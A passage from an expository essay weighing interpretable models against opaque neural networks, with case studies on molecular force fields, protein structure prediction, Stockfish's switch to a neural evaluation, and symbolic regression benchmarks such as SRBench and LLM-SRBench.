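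The difference in speed used to be greater for very large systems. Seute and colleagues used Grappa to simulate a virus in water, about a million atoms, at 101 steps per second on one graphics processor. An earlier neural potential, Allegro, had needed 4,000 processors for about the same speed. The smallest version of SO3LR Tauri takes 0.7 microseconds per atom, so a step with a million atoms should take around 0.7 seconds on one processor, roughly 70 times as long as with Grappa. A slow simulation may also cost more than the experiment it would replace. Wang and colleagues point out that an hour on a graphics processor costs about $1 and the cheapest laboratory tests can cost under $100.

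Classical simulations are also more stable. However far two bonded atoms drift apart, the spring pulls them back, whereas a neural potential can produce absurd forces for an arrangement unlike its training data. Garnet kept four proteins close to their measured shapes for 5 microseconds. Kovács and colleagues' test of a neural potential on a whole protein in water lasted one nanosecond. One of Zaverkin and colleagues' potentials, trained without clusters of salt water, failed in longer simulations of salt water. SO3LR Tauri is more stable, and its simulations of water ran without collapsing even at 400 °C, although the water was four times too dense at that temperature.

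Older force fields still predict some properties of ordinary liquids better than SO3LR Tauri does. When Kabylda and colleagues simulated water and 15 solvents, SO3LR Tauri's densities were off by 6.3% on average, compared with 2.4% for the classical force field OPLS4. SO3LR Tauri's errors in how fast molecules diffuse were 47%, compared with 28% for OPLS4.

This advantage seems to come more from the data used to fit the formula than from the formula itself. Developers tune classical force fields to measured properties of liquids, while SO3LR Tauri was trained only on quantum calculations. Garnet has a readable formula but was trained mostly on quantum data, and its density errors are three times those of OpenFF. Developers could tune a neural potential to measurements too, so classical force fields may not keep their lead on liquids.

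More accurate energies for small molecules don't necessarily lead to better drug predictions. Across eight proteins, Garnet's typical error in predicting how tightly drug candidates bind was 1.66 kcal/mol, compared with 1.50 for standard open force fields, a difference within the uncertainty. *AceFF* (2026) describes a mixed method that did improve on traditional force fields, using a neural potential for the drug molecule and the classical formula for everything else. A chemist who used AI only to fit or feed models that people understand would have to give up this method.

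### Whether anyone understands the assigned parameters

Every number that Grappa returns has a name and a unit, so a chemist can notice a bond that is much shorter or stiffer than similar ones. A chemist could not check a single weight in MACE-OFF this way. Blanco-González and colleagues used this kind of check to find that Garnet gives the oxygen and hydrogen in water charges that are too large. They traced the fault to training data from small clusters in a vacuum.

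But a parameter with a sensible label can still have a meaningless value. Different sets of parameters can produce the same energies, as Günes, Seute and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning consistent molecular mechanics force fields from first principles*. Suppose two molecules attract each other by 5 kcal/mol. The formula could assign 4 of this to electric attraction and 1 to van der Waals attraction, or the reverse, and match the quantum calculation equally well. But the two versions would behave differently in water, which strongly weakens electric forces.

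Günes and colleagues therefore also trained their network to reproduce the electric field around each molecule and the volume of each atom, both taken from quantum calculations. At least in this case, making the parameters more meaningful barely reduced the accuracy of predicted molecular shapes. The typical error was 0.266 Å, compared with 0.257 Å for Grappa.

The tables that people write by hand are also hard to read in full. Garnet's network has 207,187 weights, and one file of the traditional force field CHARMM36 lists 143,623 parameters for 635 molecules and molecular building blocks. In Garnet, an atom's parameters depend only on atoms up to two bonds away, so an amino acid gets the same parameters almost anywhere in a protein. A developer could publish those parameters as an ordinary table without the network.

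A chemist can also understand every parameter without being able to predict what a large molecule will do. The chemist knows that a higher torsion barrier makes a bond harder to twist, but generally has to run the simulation to find out how this changes the shape of a protein with thousands of atoms.

### Protein structure: where the readable model lost

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its natural shape is usually the one with the lowest free energy (energy adjusted for the effect of random motion). In principle, anyone with an accurate energy formula could find the shape by searching for the minimum. For decades this was a leading approach for proteins unlike any whose structure was known. Rosetta, one of the best-known programs, used a score of roughly this kind:

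score = w1 × van der Waals + w2 × hydrogen bonds + w3 × contact with water + …

People chose the terms and fitted the weights. The program assembled candidate shapes from fragments of known proteins and kept those with the best scores.

CASP, a contest held every two years, tests such methods on proteins whose measured structures are not yet public. Its main score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. If these percentages are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 70.

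From 2006 to 2016, the best group's median score on the hardest proteins was around 40 or lower. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. It used a network to predict distances between amino acids, then searched for a shape that fitted them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Its typical error in backbone position was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group, which also used neural networks.

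No method based only on a hand-designed energy has come close since, so the restriction loses almost all of the gain. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. A public database now holds more than 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

In simulations by Seute and colleagues, Grappa folded small proteins from unfolded chains into their measured shapes, so the physics was not fundamentally wrong. Larger proteins are much harder, partly because the energy has to be so precise. According to Zaverkin and colleagues, a protein's natural state is often only 5–15 kcal/mol more stable than its other states. In a protein of 100 amino acids, an error of 0.1 kcal/mol per amino acid, all in the same direction, adds up to 10 kcal/mol and could make a wrong shape look the most stable.

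Time is the other obstacle. Many proteins take milliseconds to fold, and simulating one millisecond takes almost three years at a rate of one microsecond a day. In 2024 Wang and colleagues put the usual speed of neural potentials at around a nanosecond a day, at which the same simulation would take nearly 3,000 years. More accurate energies alone would therefore not have been enough. Rosetta saved time by jumping between shapes instead of following the motion, but it still had to search an enormous number of shapes with an imperfect score.

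AlphaFold 2 avoided most of this search by using information that isn't in the energy formula. It compares a protein with related proteins from many species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. Around 2011 researchers wrote readable statistical models of these paired mutations. The contacts these models predicted improved energy-based methods, but mainly for proteins with many known relatives. AlphaFold 2 learned to extract far more from the same comparisons by training on well over 100,000 measured structures. Nobody has managed to write down what it learned as a usable set of rules.

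The classical formula still has a minor role in AlphaFold 2, which can use it at the end to fix colliding atoms and strained bonds. This hardly changes the accuracy of the overall shape. Someone could also treat the predicted structure as a proposal and test it, but they would need a laboratory measurement, because a force field can't reliably confirm the fold when its errors are as large as the energy differences involved.

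AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape, but not how the protein folds or moves. Opaque models of motion have less data to learn from. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) points out that there is still no large, standardised collection of folding trajectories. Günes and colleagues still describe classical force fields as the workhorse of large simulations.

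## Chess: a hand-written evaluation replaced by a neural network

Like Rosetta, which searched through possible protein shapes and scored them with a formula, a chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. Chess allows an unusually clean comparison because programmers can replace the scoring formula with a neural network without changing the search. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free program that was already among the strongest in the world, made this change in 2020 and published the results of 100,000 test games.

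The search tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. Where it stops, an evaluation function scores the position, with a positive score if White stands better. The program assumes that White will choose the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest, and works backwards to the move it should play now. Most positions allow 20 to 40 moves, so the program has to skip most of them. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per turn in a very deep search.

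### A score made of named parts

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used an evaluation that people had written. In its simplest form, such an evaluation is a weighted sum:

score = sum of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

Programmers usually express the weights in hundredths of a pawn. Here is an invented position in which each side also has a queen and two rooks, which cancel out:

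| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | 6 | 7 | 100 | −100 |
| Bishops | 1 | 0 | 330 | +330 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | 320 | −320 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 2 | −15 | +30 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | 3 | 1 | 40 | +80 |
| **Total** | | | | **+20** |

White is a pawn down but slightly ahead, mainly because Black's king is exposed. Anyone can see that if the weight on king shelter were 20, the total would be −20 and Black would be ahead. Stockfish's own evaluation had many more terms and also accounted for how active the pieces were and how close the game was to an endgame.

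*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes writing these terms as tedious trial and error, because people find it very hard to turn what they know about chess into a correct formula.

### Fitting the weights to finished games

Choosing the weights is easier to automate. In 2014 the programmer Peter Österlund, in *Texel's Tuning Method*, explained how he did this for his chess program, Texel. He took 64,000 fast games that versions of the program had played against each other, which gave about 8.8 million positions, and labelled each position with the result of its game: 1 for a White win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The computer plays out any immediate captures and converts the resulting score s into a predicted result:

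prediction = 1 / (1 + 10^(−K × s / 400))

K is a scaling constant, which Österlund set once, at 1.13. For the position above, s is 20 and the prediction is 0.53. If White went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.53)², or about 0.219. Raising the weight on king shelter from 40 to 41 raises the score to 22 and lowers the error to 0.216. The computer keeps the change if it reduces the average error over all 8.8 million positions. Otherwise it tries one unit in the other direction, and then moves on to the next weight. It stops when no single change helps. Texel had about 400 parameters, and fitting them usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer.

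This is exactly what the restriction permits, since people chose every term and the machine only set the numbers. To see how much it helped, one needs the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64, 250 points gives 0.81, and 400 gives 0.91. Tuning improved Texel by 99.6 Elo in total. Österlund did not know whether the gain was this large because the method was especially good or because the old weights had been especially bad.

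Some of the fitted weights looked absurd. A white queen on b7 lowered White's score by 128 points, more than the value of a pawn. Österlund thought the likely explanation was that a queen usually reaches b7 early in a game by taking a "poisoned" pawn, and the opponent is about to win a pawn back. The penalty was right on average but badly wrong for a queen that went there for another reason, so he suggested writing a specific rule about poisoned pawns. A neural network could learn the same coincidence, but it wouldn't appear in a list of weights for the queen.

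### The network that learned from the formula

Stockfish's network is an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design that came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Each input is a simple fact about the board, such as whether White's king is on g1 while a black knight is on f4. The first layer alone had 10,502,144 weights, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and none of them had a name like "isolated pawn".

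Earlier networks had been too slow for this kind of search. A move changes only a few inputs, so NNUE updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish's *Useful data* records that when developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the program ran at about half its normal speed and lost 68 Elo. Even with the shortcut, the first NNUE networks roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second.

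The network made up for this with better scores. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that developers trained it to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would return after a search of moderate depth. The opaque model therefore learned from the formula it replaced, and each of its scores already included some of the benefit of looking ahead.

Stockfish's developers added the network to the program on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two matches between the new evaluation and the old one, with equal thinking time. In the first, each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The network version won 24,193 games, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, so its average score was

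(24,193 + 27,264 / 2) / 60,000 = 0.6304

Turning the Elo formula around gives the difference in strength:

d = 400 × log10(0.6304 / 0.3696) = 93

In the second match, with twice the time and eight processor threads, the difference was 89 Elo. Tuning had improved Texel by slightly more than this without making anything opaque, though Texel was a weaker program with more room to improve. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) reports a gain of about 100 Elo from the same replacement in a Chinese chess program, but the old evaluation there was very simple.

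For a time Stockfish used both evaluations. On the day they added the network, the developers restricted it to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and used the faster hand-written evaluation for the rest. This hybrid gained about another 20 Elo. After that they stopped improving the hand-written evaluation, though they hoped it might supply useful inputs to the network, which it never did. The developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* describes it as "probably the best of its class", but it took up a quarter of the program's code, and removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by only about 2 Elo.

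Stockfish's developers had removed the hand-written formula by 13 July 2023. Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions, lists a cleanup from that date that followed the removal. Stockfish's documentation gives a slightly later date, August 2023. The first official release without the formula was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

### How the gap widened

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with a different kind of search, beat Stockfish, whose evaluation was hand-written. Stockfish kept improving through hand-written code alone. By the release of Stockfish 11 in January 2020, it was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost, and it had beaten a neural-network program in the final of a leading computer championship.

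Stockfish's developers later played releases 7 to 15 against each other at equal time, in games of about five seconds a side:

| Release | Year | Evaluation | Elo above Stockfish 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 7 | 2016 | Hand-written | 0 |
| Stockfish 11 | 2020 | Hand-written | 231 |
| Stockfish 12 | 2020 | Network and hand-written | 406 |
| Stockfish 13 | 2021 | Network and hand-written | 477 |
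| Stockfish 14 | 2021 | Network and hand-written | 553 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2022 | Network and hand-written | 628 |

Measured from Stockfish 7, a program that stayed at version 11 missed 43% of the total gain when version 12 came out and 63% by version 15. Part of that difference comes from better search, which the restriction would allow. The comparison is also unfair to the readable program, since its developers had stopped working on its evaluation. It gained about 58 Elo a year from version 7 to version 11. At that pace, it would have been about 360 Elo above version 7 by the spring of 2022, and about 270 behind version 15 instead of nearly 400.

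Comparing the two evaluations inside one version of Stockfish removes most of the effect of search. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network when developers removed it. The gap had been about 90 Elo three years earlier, and it grew as the network got better designs and far more training data while the hand-written evaluation stayed the same. The 250 figure probably overstates the loss too, because developers had spent those years adjusting the search to suit the network. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a forum discussion, one contributor put the gap at roughly 200 Elo.

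Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since. Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 each beat the previous release by up to 44–46 Elo. If none of those gains would have helped the old formula, the gap is now approaching 390 Elo. Some of the gains came from better search, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The loss looks larger when measured in computing time. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) adjusted Stockfish 15.1 until it matched a fixed opponent in strength. Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions per move with the network and about 4,100,000, or 50 times as many, with the hand-written evaluation. Because the hand-written evaluation takes about half as long per position, it needed roughly 25 times the computing time.

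Faster hardware does not clearly help the weaker program catch up. With more time per game, the Elo gap can shrink even as the weaker program needs a larger multiple of the stronger one's time to match it. Stockfish's developers compared versions 14 and 17, which both use networks, from balanced opening positions. Version 17 led by 108 Elo in ten-second games but only 72 in one-minute games, because strong programs draw more often when they have more time. To match version 17, however, version 14 needed about 6 times as much time in the short games and 16 times as much in the long ones.

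### Whether readable scores were more reliable

The consistency study also tested whether each evaluation's scores were consistent with each other. For example, swapping the colours and mirroring the board doesn't change the chances of the player to move, so it shouldn't change the score. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the two scores differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions with the network and 1.4% with the hand-written evaluation.

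This seems to favour the readable model, but it searched 50 times as many positions to match the network's strength. When the researchers limited both to 81,000 positions, the readable model was about as inconsistent as the network or worse. Its greater reliability probably came more from the extra search than from its readable terms.

Users clearly lost the explanation of a score. The old Stockfish could print how much each term, such as passed pawns or space, contributed to it. The same forum contributor said that grandmasters liked to compare this breakdown with the network's evaluation, since a disagreement could point to a pattern they had missed. But the breakdown covered only one position at a time. Even a person who understood every weight would have had to run the program to find out which move it would choose after examining four million positions.

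### Relative loss and sufficient ability

With a gap of 250 Elo, the readable program would score about 19% against the opaque one. The gap would hardly matter against human players. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours.

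The restriction can be judged by relative loss, which is how much worse the restricted system is than the best opaque one, or by sufficient ability, which is whether the restricted system is good enough for the job. Stockfish 11 is more than strong enough for people who want to find the mistakes in their own games, and they would gain little from the network. But it will lose a computer championship, where results depend on strength relative to the opponents. Stockfish 12 typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost.

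Many uses of AI are more like the first case. A flood warning has to be accurate and early enough for people to act on it, and it is no less useful if another country has a better forecast. Defending a computer network against attackers who use opaque AI is more like the championship. The share of the gain lost doesn't show which kind of task a system is used for, so a loss of 60% may be harmless in one kind and cause failure in the other.

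### Exact rules and unlimited games

One reason this case may not apply fully elsewhere is that the rules of chess are exact and take little computing to apply. A program can follow a line of play for 20 moves without any error in the board position, so search corrects many of the evaluation's mistakes by playing the moves out. This helps the program with the readable evaluation, and it is why more computing could replace a better evaluation. A weather model or a force field accumulates errors as it runs, and running it further ahead does not remove them.

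The second feature, unlimited practice data, helps the network more. Programs can play each other day and night, and every game ends in a clear result. Österlund needed only 64,000 games to fit 400 weights. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, another neural-network program. In a field with a few thousand expensive measurements, a network with millions of weights might have a much smaller advantage over a well-tuned formula.

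Chess also suits hand-written evaluation because people had spent centuries naming what makes a position good, and counting the pieces gives a fair first estimate. Like chess, the board game Go has exact rules and unlimited practice games, but it has no similar count to start from, and no program with a hand-written evaluation came close to the best human players. Even Segerie and Gédéon, who cite Stockfish's early progress in support of plainly coded AI, acknowledge that writing a program to beat AlphaZero at Go might be extremely difficult.

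## Searching for a formula: symbolic regression

In symbolic regression, a computer searches for the formula as well as the numbers in it, whereas in chess and molecular simulation people wrote the formula and a computer set the numbers. A person supplies data and a list of permitted symbols, such as plus, times and square root, and a program looks for a short formula that fits the data. The program may use a neural network in its search, but the resulting formula doesn't contain one.

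### How a program grows a formula

The program stores each formula as a tree. For r × √r, the multiplication sign is at the top and has two branches. One is r, and the other is a square root with another r below it. The tree has four nodes, and programs commonly use this count as the formula's length.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that scientists in several fields use. PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas and evolves them. At each step it draws 12 formulas at random from one population, usually picks the best, and makes one random change to a copy of it. The change might turn r + √r into r × √r, cut a branch off the formula's expression tree, insert a new node or alter a constant. The copy then replaces the oldest formula in the population rather than the worst, which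 keeps one early success from taking over.

About one step in a hundred combines two formulas. If the program swaps the 2 in r × 2 with the √r in 5 + √r, it gets r × √r and 5 + 2. The first may be a great improvement, and the program will soon discard the second.

Random mutations are a poor way to find a constant like 365.25, so after each long round of them, PySR fits the constants in every formula with an ordinary optimization method. This fitting is the only part of the process that the strict restriction would allow. PySR also simplifies the formulas, but only occasionally, because a useless formula can be one mutation away from a useful one. For example, x × x − x × x is always zero, but changing one x to y gives x × x − x × y.

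A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, if only by fitting the measurement errors. PySR therefore returns the most accurate formula it has found at each length, and the user looks for the length beyond which extra nodes hardly reduce the error.

### Physics tricks and language models

Instead of breeding formulas, a program could try every formula in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Einstein's formula for the momentum of a fast-moving object, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), takes 14 symbols in a compact notation. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about 3 × 10^16 strings of that length, and testing them at a million a second would take over 900 years.

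Udrescu and Tegmark's *AI Feynman* (2019) shortens the search by using properties that many physics formulas share. In one test, the program has to find the formula for the gravitational force between two objects from a table with nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. It first requires the units on both sides of the formula to match, which leaves six variables without units. It then trains a neural network on the data to estimate the force at points missing from the table. The network's estimates stay the same when both coordinates in certain pairs shift by the same amount, so only the difference within each pair matters, which leaves four variables.

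Next the program checks whether the formula splits into factors. A function f(x, y) is a product of one part that depends on x and another that depends on y if, for fixed values a and b,

f(x, y) × f(a, b) = f(x, b) × f(a, y)

The gravity formula passes such a test. The program takes the reciprocal of one of the two factors and solves each factor separately with simple polynomials. It can then discard the network.

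AI Feynman found all 100 formulas in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier public software found 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. Its neural network had 100,000 computer-generated data points for each problem, far more than most experiments provide.

Newer systems have a language model propose the formulas. In LLM-SR, the model reads a description of the variables and writes candidates as short Python functions with blanks for the constants. A standard optimizer fills in the blanks, and the most successful candidates guide the model's next proposals. Unlike random mutation, a language model can use knowledge of chemistry, such as by suggesting a term that levels off at high concentrations because chemists often use one. LaSR has a language model describe in words what the successful formulas have in common, and uses these descriptions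 to guide PySR's search. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) makes the language model an agent that runs physics-based analysis tools before choosing an equation.

### Understanding the formula afterwards

With symbolic regression, people see the structure only after the search and may not be able to make sense of it, whereas in the earlier cases they understood it before the computer started working with it. Flint's warning about machine search applies here because a search for short, accurate formulas does not require an explanation of why they work.

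*Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from supernova data. The program's formula fits almost perfectly and has 29 nodes. It contains three sines, one of which encloses an exponential, and constants such as 0.16, 5.46 and 0.76. A person could calculate it by hand but would struggle to say what any part stands for. Under the definition of understanding used for the gas equation, a person would understand this formula little better than a small neural network.

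People can keep more control with sparse regression, in which they supply a library of candidate terms and the program selects the few it needs. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, point out that this method needs relatively little data and can enforce known laws such as the conservation of energy. The program can use only the terms people wrote, which brings the method closer to the strict restriction but also prevents it from finding a law whose terms are missing from the library.

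Vinuesa and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a simple mechanism that applies widely. Galileo's model of constant gravity ignores air resistance, so it describes many real falling objects badly, but later physicists could add air resistance as a separate part. This is a good argument for science, where researchers build on earlier formulas, but it doesn't help someone who needs an accurate prediction today.

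### Kepler's law from 40 noisy points

Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to the radius r of its orbit:

T = k × r^(3/2)

In *AI to Learn (AI2L)*, Shintani tested whether a search could recover this law without leaving anything opaque in the result. Shintani set k to 1, drew 40 radii between 0.5 and 2, calculated the periods and added random errors of about 0.05. The search program, gplearn, could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. After 25 generations it returned r × √r, which equals r^(3/2).

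Shintani then compared the formula with three other models, both within the range of the data and far beyond it:

| Model | Nodes | Typical error, r from 0.5 to 2 | Typical error, r from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5 | 0.060 | 7.87 |
| Cubic polynomial | 13 | 0.020 | 43.5 |
| Random forest | – | 0.055 | 15.4 |
| r × √r | 4 | 0 | 0 |

All four look adequate within the range. At r = 10 the true period is 31.6, but the cubic has bent downwards and gives a negative period. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which returns averages of periods in its training data. Since the largest of those periods was around 2.9, the forest can't predict anything higher. The formula is the true law, so its only error in either range is computer rounding.

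The test was easy because the law uses only two of the five permitted operations, involves one variable and, with k set to 1, has no constant to find. The rivals were also weak, and two of them, the line and the cubic, are readable models. A scientist could have found the law without any search by plotting the logarithm of T against the logarithm of r, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1.5. In a second experiment, on how reaction rates rise with temperature, the search again beat the same rivals far outside the range of the data, but Shintani had included the exponential function among the permitted symbols to encourage its use.

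Cranmer tested six programs on nine historical laws, using the original measurements where they were available. PySR recovered Kepler's law, for which Kepler had data on only six planets, in all five attempts. DSR recovered it in four, and the other four programs never did. PySR found seven of the nine laws every time, but none of the six programs found the other two, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for the light that hydrogen emits. Cranmer wrote PySR and acknowledges that this may have helped it run more reliably than the others.

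Imai Aldeia and colleagues used the same six planets but first rescaled the data, as statisticians often do, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. A simple power law then needs several extra constants. The closest formula that any of their 25 programs found was

period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × distance − 0.56) + 0.78

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. The formula fits the known planets almost perfectly, but when we undo the usual rescaling, it limits any planet's period to roughly 40 years. Uranus, discovered 150 years after Kepler's death, has a period of 84 years.

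### Finding the law and predicting the data

A program can therefore predict well without finding the true formula, so benchmarks have to score the two separately. The best-known benchmark, SRBench, scores both. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) describes its 2021 edition, which compared 14 formula-search programs and seven standard machine-learning methods on 252 problems. The data came from a known formula in 130 of these problems, but the other 122 had no known formula, so the researchers could only score the predictions.

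On data without noise, a later version of AI Feynman recovered the exact formula in 53% of the cases where the formula was known, and the next best program did so in 27%. These rates fell as the researchers added noise. The program with the most accurate predictions recovered few of the formulas.

On the 122 other problems, that program, Operon, ranked ahead of XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up many decision trees. By that ranking, the restriction would have lost none of the gain. However, *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) counts 62 of these problems as synthetic. According to Imai Aldeia and colleagues, about half were variations of a single family, the Friedman datasets, which biased the results. Short formulas generate the Friedman data, so these problems suit a formula search. According to *SRBench++*, a follow-up, the 2021 results also showed that recent programs that search by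 breeding tended to do best on real-world tables. Operon's formulas could be dozens of nodes long, and an accurate formula of that size may be no easier to understand than the supernova one.

The 2025 revision, by Imai Aldeia and colleagues, has fewer but more varied problems. It includes 12 datasets without a known formula, at most a quarter of them from the Friedman family, and 12 from physics and astronomy. Each of the 25 programs ran 30 times on every dataset, with up to six hours to adjust its settings and one hour for the final search. No program did best on every dataset. Most of the top performers fitted the constants in their formulas with a separate optimization step, as PySR does.

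On the 12 scientific datasets, the programs recovered only one law, Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. For almost every other dataset, they found either a longer formula that fitted better than the known law or a shorter one that fitted worse. Nine of the datasets came from Cranmer's test, in which PySR had found seven of the laws. The two tests prepared the data differently, and the later one ran each program on one processor core instead of eight and held back a quarter of the data. Success rates in this field therefore depend on the set-up almost as much as on the program.

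The revision compares formula searches only with one another, so it does not update the comparison with XGBoost. Cava Lab's *SRBench* page recommends the revision's results over the 2021 tables for choosing programs to compare against. *ERBench* (2026) describes a general weakness of the older scores. Once SRBench had published its test problems, developers could tune new programs to them, so nobody could compare new programs fairly with old ones.

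### Tests for language models

A language model was probably trained on Feynman's lectures, so it can recite those formulas without looking at the data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) gives this as a reason to distrust scores on the older benchmarks. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems whose formulas are harder to recite. In 111 of these, they took a known physics formula and solved it for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might depend on the concentration A through a familiar term, −kA², and an invented one, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

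They scored each answer in two ways. One is whether the formula has the right form, ignoring the values of its constants. A language model judged this, and it agreed with human judges on 95% of a sample. The other is whether the predictions are within 10% at every test point. LLM-SR, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, got these results:

| Problems | Right formula | All predictions within 10% |
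|---|---|---|
| Rearranged physics formulas | 32% | 40% |
| Chemistry with invented terms | 11% | 53% |
| Biology with invented terms | 17% | 29% |
| Physics with invented terms | 10% | 36% |
| Materials science with invented terms | 20% | 88% |

In materials science, it predicted accurately in 88% of the problems but found the right formula in only 20%. The 32% on rearranged formulas was the highest recovery rate of any system in the study. Systems that recovered more formulas also tended to predict better outside the range of their data, which fits what happened with Kepler's law. Language models given a problem's description but no data recovered at most 7% of the rearranged formulas.

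Results from 2026 show progress mainly in prediction. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports the best scores in all five groups of problems, measured by average error and by how often predictions are within 1%. Methods still rarely recover the true formula. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used a stronger language model, GPT-5, as a more careful judge and found single-digit recovery rates across the methods it compared.

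The search method used with the language model also matters. *RISR* (2026) combines a language model's proposals with learned edits to the formula's structure, then fits corrections to the remaining error. When a language model searched for formulas on its own, its predictions were within 1% on 8% of the problems and within 0.1% on none. In one set of runs, LLM-SR's predictions were within 1% on 36% of the problems and within 0.1% on 14%.

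These searches used small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters in L2G-SR and 30 billion in RISR, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest AI of 2026 could find. The coding agents that helped Xia refine a river model were much stronger, though Xia often had to redirect them.

### A formula for cloud cover

Climate models have to estimate what fraction of each grid cell is cloudy, because cloud cover strongly affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so the estimate requires an approximate formula. Cranmer mentions a new formula for cloud cover among PySR's early results.

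The climate scientist Arthur Grundner and colleagues found a formula for cloud cover using a simulation detailed enough to show individual storms. They averaged the simulation over cells the size of those in climate models, trained neural networks to predict cloud cover from the averages, and searched for formulas that did the same. Their best formula has 11 fitted parameters and explains 94% of the variation in cloud cover, close to the accuracy of the networks. It is also more accurate than an older formula that people had written. On this task, then, using a formula instead of a network kept most of the networks' improvement over the older formula.

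The formula is a sum of three parts. The first depends on humidity and temperature, the second on how quickly humidity changes with height, and the third on how much water and ice the air contains. Scientists can connect the second part to the low sheets of cloud that form over cool oceans, where moist air lies under much drier air. The researchers helped by choosing a few useful inputs and requiring the formula to respect physical limits, such as predicting no clouds where there is no water or ice.

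The formula adapted better than the networks did to new data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. That is an advantage for a climate model, which has to work in conditions outside its training data. But cloud cover is only one process in such a model, so a small loss of accuracy there does not show how much the whole model would lose if formulas replaced every network.

### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

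People could also train an opaque network and then extract a formula from it. This assumes that the network predicts well because it has learned something like a law. Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using a network trained to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Shintani gives the network's accuracy as 99.99%.

Anyone who understands orbits through Newton's mechanics can also work out the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network further on a few examples of these forces and examined how it extended them to other cases, a method they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples fit many patterns, so the pattern the network follows shows what it had learned before. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have predicted forces that follow Newton's law.

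When the researchers ran a symbolic regression on the predicted forces, they got complicated formulas that did not resemble Newton's law and that changed with the set of solar systems they used. The same search found the right law when the force predictions came from a model that had access to the planets' true state.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on its moves tended to treat different board positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves. Networks that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the underlying rules.

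None of this made the network worse at predicting orbits like those in its training data, so a user who needed only those predictions lost nothing. But it is a problem for plans, such as Tegmark's, to train a network on a task and then replace the network with readable code. The network may contain many narrow rules that work well together, and a search for one formula to describe them will return a short formula that is wrong. For orbits, it is safer to run the search directly on the data.

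### Noise, many variables and systems with no short law

Even a simple law can be hard to find in noisy data. Hubble's law, that distant galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance, is a straight line through zero. On Hubble's 1929 measurements, PySR found it in all five attempts, DSR in one, and the other four programs in none. When measurements are this scattered, a longer formula can score higher than the true law by fitting the errors. Someone who didn't already know the law couldn't be sure which formula to keep.

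Extra variables make the search much larger. Adding 20 variables to an alphabet of 15 symbols multiplies the number of 14-symbol strings by about 140,000. Programs therefore select a few variables first, often with an opaque method. PySR, for example, can use an ensemble of decision trees. If this step drops a variable that matters only in combination with another, the search can't use it. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites a test in which most of 12 programs performed poorly on 28 datasets from cosmology and particle astrophysics.

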